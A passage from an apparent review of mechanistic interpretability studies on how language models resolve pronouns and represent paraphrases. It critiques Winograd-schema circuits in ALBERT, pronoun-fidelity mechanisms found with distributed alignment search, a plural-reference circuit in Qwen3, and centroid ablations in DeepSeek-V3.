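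Good schemas are also hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the originals, managed about three an hour, and the usual test set has only 273 sentences. For WinoGrande, Keisuke Sakaguchi and others paid crowd workers to write about 44,000. To remove items with give-away words, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on a language model's representations of the sentences and repeatedly discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers solved. This left 12,282 sentences. The filter often removed only one sentence of a pair, so just over half of the remaining sentences have no partner and can't be used for patching. Some are also faulty. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves.

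### Heads that attend to the right noun

A pronoun's antecedent is the earlier expression it refers back to. The first searches for coreference heads looked for heads whose attention links the two. Clark and colleagues searched BERT using OntoNotes, a corpus of news, conversations and web text in which annotators have marked which expressions corefer, meaning that they refer to the same person or thing. They checked whether each expression with an antecedent attended most to a correct one. In the best head, 65% of these expressions did, and 64% of the pronouns. Picking the nearest other expression scored 27%, and a short list of rules about matching words, gender and number scored 69%.

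*Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduced a corpus of 4,454 Wikipedia passages, each with an ambiguous pronoun and two names of the same gender. It tested the attention heads of a transformer trained to translate English into German, rather than a language model in the usual sense. The best of the 48 heads had an F1 score of 55.0, compared with 41.5 for random choice and 65.2 for a rule that mostly matches grammatical roles, such as a subject pronoun with a subject name. The paper also reports, without figures, that the best heads differed between models.

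These results are only correlational, like the treebank results for attention heads. Neither corpus consists of minimal pairs, so a head could also find the antecedent by its grammatical role or by matching words. BERT's head did best on proper names (73%), where matching the main word alone scores 67%.

### Following the changed word through ALBERT

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, intervened on language models to find out whether they build a situation model, a representation of the people, things and relations that a text implies. One of their sentences is "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful", where the blank stands for the pronoun. The blank refers to Paul because he is the one who tried to call. Replacing "successful" with "available" makes it refer to George.

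They focused on the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that also fills in blanks. It has 12 layers with 64 heads each, and all the layers share the same weights. Head 8 in layer 3 is therefore the same head as head 8 in layer 10, applied to different input, so they counted 64 heads rather than 768.

The corpus has 200 pairs, 38 from a version of the original challenge and 162 from the filtered part of WinoGrande. Yamakoshi and colleagues kept pairs in which the verb after the blank shows whether its subject is singular or plural. This let them write versions in which grammar alone determines the answer.

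| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful / available |
| Context and grammar | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful / wasn't available |
| Grammar only | They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___ / wasn't ___ |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible / available |

The model's answer is the candidate, Paul or George, that it gives the higher probability at the blank. ALBERT got both sentences right in only 63 of the 200 context pairs (31.5%), compared with 94.1% for people. Tossing a coin for each sentence would give 25%, so some of these successes may be luck. But the changed word moved ALBERT's preference in the right direction in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The main analysis uses only pairs that ALBERT got right in both the context and the grammar-only conditions. The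 reported statistics imply 58 such pairs, so the circuit describes how ALBERT handles about 29% of the corpus.

The intervention is activation patching, which swaps one vector, at one layer and one token, between the two sentences of a pair. The log odds ratio measures the effect, as in CausalGym. A positive effect means the swap moved ALBERT's preference away from the correct candidate.

Swapping the changed word's vector in the early layers reversed ALBERT's preference, as expected, because this is nearly the same as changing the word itself. The effect began to fade around layer 9 (counting from 0). Swaps at the blank had a significant effect from layer 6, swaps at the other words from layer 7, and swaps at the two candidates from layer 9. The candidates still had a larger effect than the blank at layer 11, the last layer. In the grammar-only case, the blank had the largest effect from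 layer 7 onwards. Swapping synonyms had no significant effect, so a different word alone is not enough to shift the preference.

Yamakoshi and colleagues conclude that information from the changed word first collects at other words, then reaches the candidates, and finally guides attention from the blank. The large effects at the candidates support the later part of this route. The beginning is less certain because, although they write that the other words are affected before the blank, their own figures show the first significant effect at the blank one layer before the first at the other words.

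### The heads in the circuit

Yamakoshi and colleagues then swapped the output of one head at a time. Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and position after correction for multiple tests, and 11 passed a stricter threshold (p < 0.001).

They also swapped the vectors from which a head computes its output, to see what these heads do. A head gives every token a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much the first attends to the second, and the second's value is what the first receives. Swapping the value at the changed word tests whether a head carries information away from that word. The table shows the five heads they use as examples. The effect is t divided by the square root of 58, which is the average effect in standard deviations across the pairs.

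| Head | What they swapped | Layer | t | Effect | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Value at the changed word | 6 | 4.9 | 0.64 | Carries information to other words |
| 8 | Value at the changed word | 10 | 6.1 | 0.80 | Carries information to other words |
| 45 | Output at the candidates | 8 | 6.9 | 0.91 | Brings information to the candidates |
| 53 | Output at the candidates | 11 | 7.1 | 0.93 | Brings information to the candidates |
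| 60 | Key at the candidates | 11 | 8.0 | 1.05 | Directs the blank's attention to one candidate |

These effects are consistent from pair to pair, although standardised figures don't show how far each head moves the probabilities. The evidence that the heads form a chain is weaker. Head 8's effect in the table is at layer 10, so head 45 acts too early, at layer 8, to pass on that information. The layers share their weights, so head 8 could do the same job earlier, and in the sentence about Paul its output at the comma mattered around layer 8. A direct test would swap head 8's output while holding head 45's at its original value. If the heads do form a chain, much of head 8's effect should disappear.

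Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that swapping one head at a time can miss backup heads and treats heads that work only in combination as separate contributors. They also did not run the 23 heads with everything else ablated, so the circuit has no faithfulness score. The largest version of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, gave similar results layer by layer.

### Separating context from grammar

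A head that matters for Winograd pairs might matter for pronouns in general, so Yamakoshi and colleagues compared each head's effects in the context and grammar-only conditions, at every layer and type of position. They called an effect context-specific if it was significant only in the context condition. Many heads, including the five in the table, had context-specific effects in earlier layers, especially at words other than the candidates and the blank. Grammar-specific effects were more common at the blank.

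A head is specific to one task only at a particular layer and position, and the same head can take part in both tasks. Head 8, for example, seems to carry information from "successful" to the comma in the sentence about Paul, and from the verb to the blank in the grammar-only version.

The comparison also has a statistical weakness. An effect can be just significant in one condition and just short of significance in the other, even if the two effects are almost equal. Directly testing whether the two effects differ would avoid this problem.

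The two conditions differ in where the cue appears, as well as in the kind of knowledge they require. "Weren't" comes right after the blank, while "successful" comes later. A plural verb also lets the model favour the plural candidate at the blank without first sending information to either candidate. A closer control might use sentences like "They tried to call George but ___ had hurt themselves / himself", where the grammatical cue comes after the verb. Yamakoshi and colleagues call the pattern highly exploratory.

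### A situation model or a preference for certain words

Yamakoshi and colleagues raise the more basic concern that ALBERT may solve the pairs from word associations alone. Given only "___ was tasty", a reader would choose "pie" over "boat" without knowing the rest of the sentence. If ALBERT does the same, the circuit carries a preference between words rather than information about the situation described.

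To check this, they compared the changed word's initial embedding, which contains no context, with those of the two candidates, and chose the more similar candidate. This shortcut got both sentences right in 31 of the 200 pairs (15.5%). It solved 9 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right (14%) and 22 of the other 137 (16%), so ALBERT was no better on pairs that the shortcut could solve. A different similarity measure gave almost the same result.

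This is good evidence against the simplest shortcut, but a model can learn that pies are tasty without giving "pie" and "tasty" similar embeddings. Showing ALBERT only the last clause and measuring how often it still chose correctly would be more informative. Another option is to repeat the search using only pairs whose candidates are names. The word "available" does not favour George over Paul, so heads found on those pairs could not be carrying this kind of preference.

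Even then, the model might rely on associations between phrases. Kocijan and colleagues give an example in which Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". The phrase "moving out of his old house" is far more common than "moving out of his new house", and that difference is enough to settle what "it" means. ALBERT could similarly have learned that the person who "tried to" do something is often the one described as "successful". The interventions trace the changed word's influence through the model, but they don't show whether the model represents the situation.

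### Shortcuts, memorised items and the challenge's defeat

The original challenge also contains word associations, despite its rules. Kocijan and colleagues report that other researchers found them in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%). In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" "repaired" or "removed". People repair roofs and remove trees, so a model can answer by association. Patching would still find heads that carry information from "repaired" to "roof", and they would look like coreference heads. Such sentences are probably too few to produce the average result alone, but analysing them separately would show whether the model uses the same heads for them as for the rest.

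Memorised items would be harder to spot. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) cites an estimate that the training data of Llama and other language models may include up to 30% of the original test items. If a model has seen an item with its answer, the changed word may only help it recall which version it is reading, and the circuit would be performing factual recall. This risk is lower for the ALBERT study, because most of its pairs come from WinoGrande, where the estimated overlap is close to zero, but these estimates do not cover ALBERT's own training data.

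In 2019, a model trained further on WinoGrande reached 90.1% on the 273 original sentences. Kocijan and colleagues consider the challenge defeated but deny that the winning systems have common sense. They think it was a mistake to assume that machines must use common sense for a task because people do. They add that a system might "know" that small objects fit better in large containers when it interprets a pronoun, yet fail to use this knowledge for anything else.

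For the same reason, even perfect accuracy on the pairs would not justify naming the heads after a situation model. The name would be better supported if swapping those heads also changed the model's answers to other questions about the situation, such as whether Paul spoke to George.

### Schemas and ordinary pronouns

Porada and Cheung tested whether systems that do better on Winograd schemas also do better on pronouns in ordinary text. They compared Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with 32 examples, with Maverick, a smaller system trained on OntoNotes specifically for coreference. For each pronoun, the system had to choose between two candidate antecedents.

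| Corpus | Source of the sentences | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Maverick (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Natural text | 87 | 96 |
| OntoGUM | Natural text | 84 | 90 |
| GAP | Natural text | 77 | 88 |
| Original challenge | Written as schemas | 82 | 71 |
| WinoGrande (people only) | Written as schemas | 80 | 60 |

Llama did better on the schemas and Maverick on natural text. Much of Maverick's lead on OntoNotes comes from training on that corpus, since a version trained on another corpus scored only 71% on it. But the version trained on OntoNotes also beat Llama on OntoGUM and GAP, so familiarity with the test corpus doesn't fully explain its advantage on natural text.

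Ordinary pronouns often must match their antecedents in gender or number, but Winograd schemas exclude these clues by design. Porada and Cheung therefore suspected that Llama was failing to use them. Stating the gender of each expression in the prompt raised its accuracy on another natural corpus only from 86% to 87%, and stating the number didn't help.

They suggest another explanation, which they did not test. Language models learn to predict words that fit, and in a schema the antecedent is also the noun that fits best in the pronoun's place. In ordinary text, the noun that fits best may not be the antecedent.

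This distinction matters for the ALBERT circuit because Yamakoshi and colleagues removed the pronoun from every sentence. ALBERT only had to choose between "Paul" and "George" for the blank, without interpreting "he". The 23 heads could therefore belong to a mechanism for filling in nouns. Keeping the pronoun and putting the blank later could test this, as in "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available. The person who wasn't available was ___." Choosing which pronoun to write is a separate behaviour with its own circuits.

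Porada and Cheung compared only accuracy, so their results don't show that models use different heads for schemas and ordinary pronouns. A model could use the same heads for both, plus others for ordinary text.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) extends the argument to coreference tests in general. The thesis reuses the 2024 experiments, so it is not independent confirmation. Porada argues that corpora define coreference differently and that tests meant to measure the same ability can rank models differently. A circuit found with one corpus therefore depends on that corpus's definition. A researcher would need to show that ALBERT's heads also matter for pronouns in OntoNotes or GAP before calling them coreference heads. Those corpora do not supply matched passages for patching, so the test would require ablation or a new set of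 edited passages.

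## Generated pronoun sentences: several mechanisms for one choice

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with Winograd schemas by generating text that shows which pronoun is right. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) does this with a corpus called RUFF. One item begins "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full", and the model must fill the blank in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns". The answer is "her" because the first sentence uses that pronoun for the accountant. Patching requires pairs of items that differ in only one word and have different answers, and changing "her" to "his" in the first sentence produces such a pair.

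RUFF combines 180 final sentences, one for each of 60 occupations in three grammatical cases, with all-purpose openings about hunger, tiredness or mood. Sentences about a second person with a different pronoun can go in between, bringing the total to over 5 million items. Two people each filled in the pronoun in 600 items with 99.8% accuracy. Adding one sentence about another person lowered language models' accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

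World knowledge still helps with some items. For example, a janitor is more likely than a child to have to mop the floor again. Gautam and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could get every item right by repeating the first pronoun in the text.

### Three mechanisms and the items that separate them

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside models for three mechanisms that could produce the pronoun:

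- Group binding stores the occupation and its stated pronoun as a unit and retrieves the pronoun when the occupation comes up again.
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun in the story.
- Stereotype supplies the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation, whatever the story says.

One item refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The model must complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". Group binding gives "they", recency gives "she", and stereotype gives "he" if the model associates technicians with men.

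Trinley and colleagues searched for each mechanism with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many directions to swap. The directions form a subspace, and each swap copies the values in it from the model's run on a source text into its run on a base text. The researchers built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 items. In each set, two of the mechanisms should produce the same pronoun from the source and the third a different one. The table gives their example for each set, with the predicted pronouns in the last three columns.

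| Mechanism isolated | Base: technician, customer | Source: technician | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | they, she | she | she | she | he |
| Recency | they, she | he | he | she | he |
| Group binding | they, he | she | she | he | he |

The recency column lists the customer's pronoun from the base, which is puzzling because the source texts in these examples don't mention a customer, and their latest pronoun is the technician's own. The occupation is the same in both texts, so the stereotype doesn't change either. If the rest of the items follow this pattern, a swap that moved only the recency or stereotype value would change nothing. A high score for either mechanism could then mean that DAS had found a way to push the model towards a certain pronoun without moving the information the mechanism is supposed to use.

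### Recovering the mechanisms

The score is intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the predicted pronoun after the swap. Random choice among "he", "she" and "they" would score about 0.33. Trinley and colleagues trained DAS at every second layer of six models and kept the best layer for each mechanism, shown in brackets.

| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
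|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (8) | 0.78 (8) | 0.74 (8) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 (12) | 0.78 (6) | 0.60 (2) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 (14) | 0.64 (16) | 0.67 (14) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 (10) | 0.72 (5) | 0.76 (10) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 (10) | 1.00 (10) | 0.90 (15) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 (14) | 0.76 (14) | 0.84 (7) |

Every mechanism scored well above 0.33 somewhere in every model, and the strongest mechanism differed between models. The evidence that the mechanisms sit at different depths is weaker. In Llama, all three peaked at the same layer. For OLMo-2-7B, the main example, the paper gives the peak layers as 14, 16 and 14 in one place and 8, 6 and 0 in another.

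The layer search used a mixture of items, so a mechanism could score well just because its predictions matched another's. Trinley and colleagues therefore trained DAS again on each diagnostic set. The mechanism each set was meant to isolate had the highest accuracy in only 10 of the 18 model-set combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, all three mechanisms scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every set, so DAS could be trained to produce almost any of the predicted pronouns.

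A transfer test is more informative because it involves no further training. Trinley and colleagues froze the subspace learned for each mechanism and tested it on all three sets. On the set that isolates recency, the recency subspace scored highest in all six models, with accuracies from 0.68 to 0.99. On the set that isolates group binding, the group-binding subspace didn't score highest in any model. On the set that isolates stereotype, the stereotype and group-binding subspaces scored within 0.07 of each other in four models. They conclude that these two overlap while recency is distinct, which is reasonable but doesn't fit their description of all three as separable.

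### Recovered or used?

A swap can succeed even if the model doesn't use the swapped directions on ordinary items, so the CausalGym study included a control with arbitrary words. Trinley and colleagues report neither this control nor a comparison with random subspaces. The problem is less severe for their swaps because they are linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that more flexible, non-linear methods can exceed 80% intervention accuracy even in models with random weights.

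Linear swaps can still exaggerate an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with copying the model's whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. DAS trained with cross-entropy, the objective that Trinley and colleagues used, moved the output further than copying the whole activation did in most places inside the network, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Swapping part of an activation can change the output more than swapping all of it if the rest pushes the output back. Training DAS to match a target effect instead of maximising the new answer's probability removed most of the excess.

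A swap can also work through a normally dormant pathway, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed with a small example network. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how readily DAS finds such pathways by planting some in real models. The planted pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, which included generated pronoun prompts like "The king from Paris said that". When they trained DAS on the altered models, most of its successes on these prompts (81–100%) depended mainly on the planted pathways, at least for the kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range.

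In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successes that depended on abnormal neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such activity, but only when they barred DAS from the directions it would normally use. The pronoun results may still be right, but the accuracies alone can't rule out that some successes depended on abnormal activity.

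### Combining the three mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues also tried to predict what ten models do after ordinary patching of the whole activation, without DAS. If group binding, recency and stereotype predict the pronouns g, r and s, the score of pronoun a is

score(a) = w_G [a = g] + w_R(r) [a = r] + w_S(s) [a = s]

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights, turned the scores into probabilities and compared these with the model's own. The similarity was between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 means identical probabilities. They describe this as explaining 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour, but the measure is generous when there are only three options. If a model gave the pronouns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, a guess of one third each would have a similarity of 0.94.

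Comparing versions of the formula is more useful. Leaving out group binding lowered the similarity by at most 0.024 and slightly raised it in two models. Leaving out both recency and stereotype lowered it from 0.915 to 0.700 in Qwen2.5-7B. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that group binding contributes little. However, group binding has a single weight, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for each pronoun, so they can also absorb a general preference for, say, "he".

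For at least some of the models, accuracy on ordinary items counts against this conclusion. Gemma-2-9B was right on 80.4% of items with one sentence about another person. Recency always gives the wrong answer on these items, and stereotype gives the right one only when it matches the stated pronoun, about a third of the time if the pronouns are equally common. Gemma was also right on 81.1% of the items whose answer was "they", although without context it didn't prefer "they" for any of the 60 occupations. It must be using the pronoun in the opening sentence, either through group binding or by repeating the first pronoun. The diagnostic examples can't distinguish these two explanations because the technician always comes first.

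With one sentence about another person, Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was right on 90.5% of items whose answer was "he" but only 3.7% of those whose answer was "they". A strong stereotype mechanism could explain this, but so could a fixed preference for "he", which was the model's default for nearly every occupation. In OLMo-2-1B, "he" was the default for all 60 occupations, so no item could distinguish a stereotype from a fixed preference.

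### Heads that copy the pronoun

Trinley and colleagues also looked for attention heads behind the mechanisms. They swapped the technician's and customer's sentences, patched heads between the two versions and ranked the heads by how much they favoured the technician's pronoun. Ablating the top 11 heads lowered accuracy on 50 new items from 0.94 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-1B and from 0.80 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-7B. Ablating 11 random heads lowered it by at most 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the chosen heads mattered no more than random ones.

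The large drops show that a few heads are important in some models, but it is less clear whether they retrieve a bound pair of occupation and pronoun. The ranking would miss a head that always retrieved the technician's pronoun, because that head would do the same thing in both versions.

A similar search for heads that repeat the latest pronoun found no small group with large effects. Ablating the one head chosen in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which Trinley and colleagues take as a sign that two routes compete. But in their example for this test, the latest pronoun refers to the technician, so repeating it would have given the right answer.

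### "Them" or "her"

A pronoun can also refer to a group. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which can continue with "them" or "her". They made two corrupted versions in which "them" is less likely. One replaces "sister" with "bike", and the other replaces "and" with "with". They generated 300 prompts of each of the first two kinds and patched only those for which the model had chosen the plural pronoun.

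They patched activations from a corrupted prompt into the original run, one component at a time, and measured the percentage change in the probability of "them". To measure a component's direct effect, they also held the later components at their original values, a method called path patching. The logit difference between "them" and "her" would have been a better measure, because the probability of "them" also falls if the model becomes less likely to predict any pronoun.

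Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the output. The study names three groups of heads, written here as layer.head.

| Heads | Proposed role | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| 23.12 and 23.13 | Select the pronoun | From "at" to "Mary" and "sister", with more on "sister"; mainly to "Mary" in the "bike" version |
| 17.9 | Form the plural group | From "at" to all of "Mary and her sister"; only as far as "her" in the "bike" version, and only to "Mary with" in the "with" version |
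| 13.6 | Link pronouns to earlier mentions | From "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John" |

The model preferred the plural pronoun more strongly when the heads in layer 23 attended more to the second noun relative to the first (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). Both correlations pool the "sister" and "bike" prompts, so they may largely reflect the difference between the two kinds of prompt. For head 23.12 or 23.13, patching the information available to the head at "sister" had a strong effect, but patching the query at the word "at", which determines what the head searches for, had none.

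That result makes the role of head 17.9 uncertain. Dang and colleagues found that the head affects the layer-23 heads through the information at "sister", but they infer its role from its attention pattern at "at". Attention carries information only to later tokens, so what the head writes at "at" can't reach the earlier token "sister". Its attention pattern at "sister" would be better evidence.

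The same attention patterns appeared with a second template, in Qwen3-0.6B and in GPT2-medium. Dang and colleagues report no faithfulness score for the circuit. They acknowledge that they did little to investigate the MLP blocks, although a late one had a strong effect, and that the circuit may not be unique to coreference. Because "bike" is a thing and "sister" is a person, some heads might only detect whether the last noun is a person. The "with" version keeps "sister", which helps distinguish that explanation from grouping, but the heads could also be responding to the word "and".

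### Giving each mechanism its own answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show how to separate rival mechanisms more cleanly. In their original text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first. If that activation carries the position of Ann's clause (second), the model should answer "jam". If it carries her name, the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the food she loves in the second text, "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

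The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have carried the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. When they patched the same layer as before, the model didn't answer "cod". When they patched the next layer, it did, so it could name a food missing from the first text. The activation at the earlier layer therefore seems to have carried a pointer.

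With 20 clauses, position determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A model can therefore reach the right answer through different mechanisms depending on where the fact appears, and measuring only accuracy on a corpus would not reveal this.

Several mechanisms can also produce the same pronoun. If the technician is "he" and the story mentions nobody else, group binding and recency both give "he", as does stereotype in most of the models, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. A story could separate group binding from repeating the first pronoun by introducing a customer as "she", then the technician as "they", then a visitor as "he". The first-pronoun rule would give "she", group binding "they" and recency "he". Stereotype would give one of the same three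 answers, so separating it too would take a second set of stories with the pronouns assigned differently.

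## Paraphrase sets: separating meaning from wording

Most of the behaviours so far end in a choice between particular next words, such as "is" and "are" or "he" and "she". Paraphrase has no such fixed answer, and the word can refer to three behaviours: judging whether two sentences mean the same, representing them with similar activations, or rewording a text. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, it might represent two sentences with similar activations in a middle layer but wrongly answer that their meanings differ. ParaRel's reworded prompts instead test whether a model gives the same fact each time.

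### Judging whether two sentences mean the same

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) has 5,801 pairs of sentences from news articles. In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) had two people judge each pair and a third settle disagreements. The judges accepted 67% of the pairs as equivalent, but by a loose standard. For example, any two of four reports about the genome of an oak-killing pathogen would count as paraphrases, although only one mentions that the pathogen had killed tens of thousands of trees. The judges agreed 84% of the time, and attempts to make the task more precise mostly lowered agreement.

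Every MRPC pair shares at least three words, and the average word overlap is high (0.7). This excludes paraphrases with no words in common, such as "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", an example from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025).

Quora Question Pairs has about 400,000 pairs of real questions, but few pairs share most of their words and differ in meaning. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only 20% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words are not paraphrases. A model that ignored word order and always answered "same meaning" would be right on 80% of those pairs.

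PAWS was their remedy. One of its pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Both questions use the same six words once each, so a model that only counts words cannot tell them apart. Word overlap is the main confound in paraphrase research, since these two questions share every word but differ in meaning, while Wahle's pair about procrastination has the same meaning with no words in common.

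Zhang and colleagues made many of the pairs by swapping words of the same type, using a language model to pick natural-sounding results. They made others by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. Swapping changed the meaning in 88% of the Wikipedia pairs, while translating preserved it in 95%.

This could have created a new shortcut, because swapping keeps exactly the same words, while translation often replaces one or two. To balance the Wikipedia set, Zhang and colleagues also paired swapped sentences with back-translated versions of the same originals. A model that only counts words failed to learn the task even after training on PAWS, which suggests that the words alone are not enough to predict the answers.

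BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored over 90% on Quora but only 33% on PAWS questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised the PAWS score to 85%. So BERT can learn to use word order, but a high score on Quora is poor evidence that it does. If a researcher localised paraphrase judgement with Quora pairs alone, the components they found might only measure word overlap.

### A centroid for meaning and one for syntax

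*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studies how DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, represents sentences. It averages the activations of several sentences into a "centroid", on the reasoning that this should keep what the sentences share and cancel out much of the rest.

| Sentence | Use |
|---|---|
| We must carefully observe the rules | Original |
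| We can barely see the stars | Part of the syntax centroid |
| Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas | Part of the meaning centroid |
| The rules must be followed with care | Paraphrase, for testing |

The syntax centroid averages sentences that share the original's sequence of parts of speech but have unrelated meanings. The meaning centroid averages translations of the original into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and excludes both the original and its English paraphrase. The corpus has about 2,000 original sentences of 6 to 10 words in 96 grammatical patterns. Chatbots wrote nearly all of the corpus, and people checked part of it by hand.

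Acevedo and colleagues remove a centroid by subtracting the part of the sentence's activation that lies along it. This is the same one-direction ablation that Jiang tested, except that the direction removed is specific to each sentence.

### Effects by layer

Acevedo and colleagues' first comparison paired each original sentence with its nearest neighbour among the other originals, then ranked how close the paraphrases of those two sentences were, relative to the other paraphrases. They also did the reverse, starting from the paraphrases. The similarity score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if they are unrelated. A high score does not require close matches, because with 2,000 sentences an average rank of 200 in both directions would give 0.8.

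Similarity between originals and paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central layers and lower again at the last layer. Removing each sentence's meaning centroid strongly reduced this similarity, mainly in the central layers. Similarity fell less in a control that permuted the centroids so that each sentence lost the centroid of an unrelated one.

Sentences with the same grammatical pattern were similar in every layer, with similarity above 0.7 when the comparison preserved token order. Removing the syntax centroid lowered the similarity considerably. The control is less convincing here, because removing a different pattern's centroid also had a strong effect in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues do not explain this effect.

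They then ran two more tests. In one, a classifier had to name a sentence's grammatical pattern. In the other, a sentence's own paraphrase had to be among the three paraphrases in the corpus most similar to it. The table gives DeepSeek-V3's success rate on each test, using the best layer for that test.

| Removed from each sentence | Pattern classification | Paraphrase retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
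| Its meaning centroid | 85 | 66 |
| A random meaning centroid | 85 | 83 |
| Its syntax centroid | 10 | 90 |
| A random syntax centroid | 81 | 85 |

In Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, removing the correct syntax centroid cut classification accuracy to 1%, about chance level. Removing the correct meaning centroid cut retrieval from 91% to 66% in Qwen and from 55% to 42% in Gemma. Because each score comes from the best layer for that condition, the drop at a particular layer could be larger.

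The collapse in classification does not prove that the ablation erased the pattern, because Acevedo and colleagues did not retrain the classifier after the ablation, as Jiang recommends. They had also trained it on the same kind of sentences that make up the syntax centroids, so removing the centroid for a sentence's pattern takes away much of what the classifier uses to recognise that pattern. A new classifier might even identify the pattern from which direction is missing.

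Retrieval fell much less, so most of the information it depends on remained. The two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations in the middle layers.

The two kinds of test also give conflicting evidence on whether meaning depends on syntax. Removing the syntax centroid lowered the neighbourhood similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers, but slightly improved retrieval. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the ablation may discard information that matters for meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. That would explain the lower similarity but not the better retrieval. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have reworded sentences with the same syntactic pattern in similar ways. Grammar would then have helped the neighbourhoods match but made the one correct paraphrase harder to pick out. Ablating meaning barely affected syntax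 on either test, so the evidence that syntax is independent of meaning is stronger.

### Is the meaning centroid more than a set of words?

Chinese and Arabic sentences share almost no written words with English, so the centroid of the translations cannot just reflect English vocabulary. But a model may represent "rules" and "reglas" similarly, in which case the centroid could capture which concepts a sentence mentions without capturing how they relate to one another.

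Such a list would be enough to pass the retrieval test. The paraphrase about rules is compared mostly with sentences on unrelated topics, and it repeats the word "rules". Acevedo and colleagues removed pairs with a word overlap of 0.65 or more, which still allows many shared words. The permuted control shows that the centroid is specific to the sentence's content, but it doesn't separate the sentence's concepts from its overall meaning, because an unrelated sentence differs in both.

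A PAWS-style control would test whether a centroid captures who did what to whom. For "The president advised the doctor", a researcher could remove a centroid built from translations of "The doctor advised the president". If this lowered retrieval as much as removing the correct centroid did, the correct centroid would mostly reflect which people and actions the sentence mentions.

Wu and Khosla (2026) ran a related comparison between 16 models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They measured the distances between each model's activations for many sentences, then correlated these distances between models. The average correlation was 0.47. It fell only to 0.44 when one model in each pair received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when that model received the original words in scrambled order. Shared words therefore don't explain all the agreement,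 although scrambled text might disturb the activations simply because it is unusual input. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched better than paraphrases did, which suggests that early activations mostly reflect which words are present.

Swapping who did what to whom, in pairs partly drawn from PAWS, barely changed the correlation. Changes to negation, such as turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" into "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla conclude that agreement on the role-swapped sentences comes largely from shared words.

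Their measure could miss a real difference, though, because it compares each altered sentence with other sentences in the corpus, not with its own original. A model could represent the president's and the doctor's roles correctly and still place both versions at about the same distance from a sentence about a bicycle.

### Alike for paraphrases, apart for other meanings

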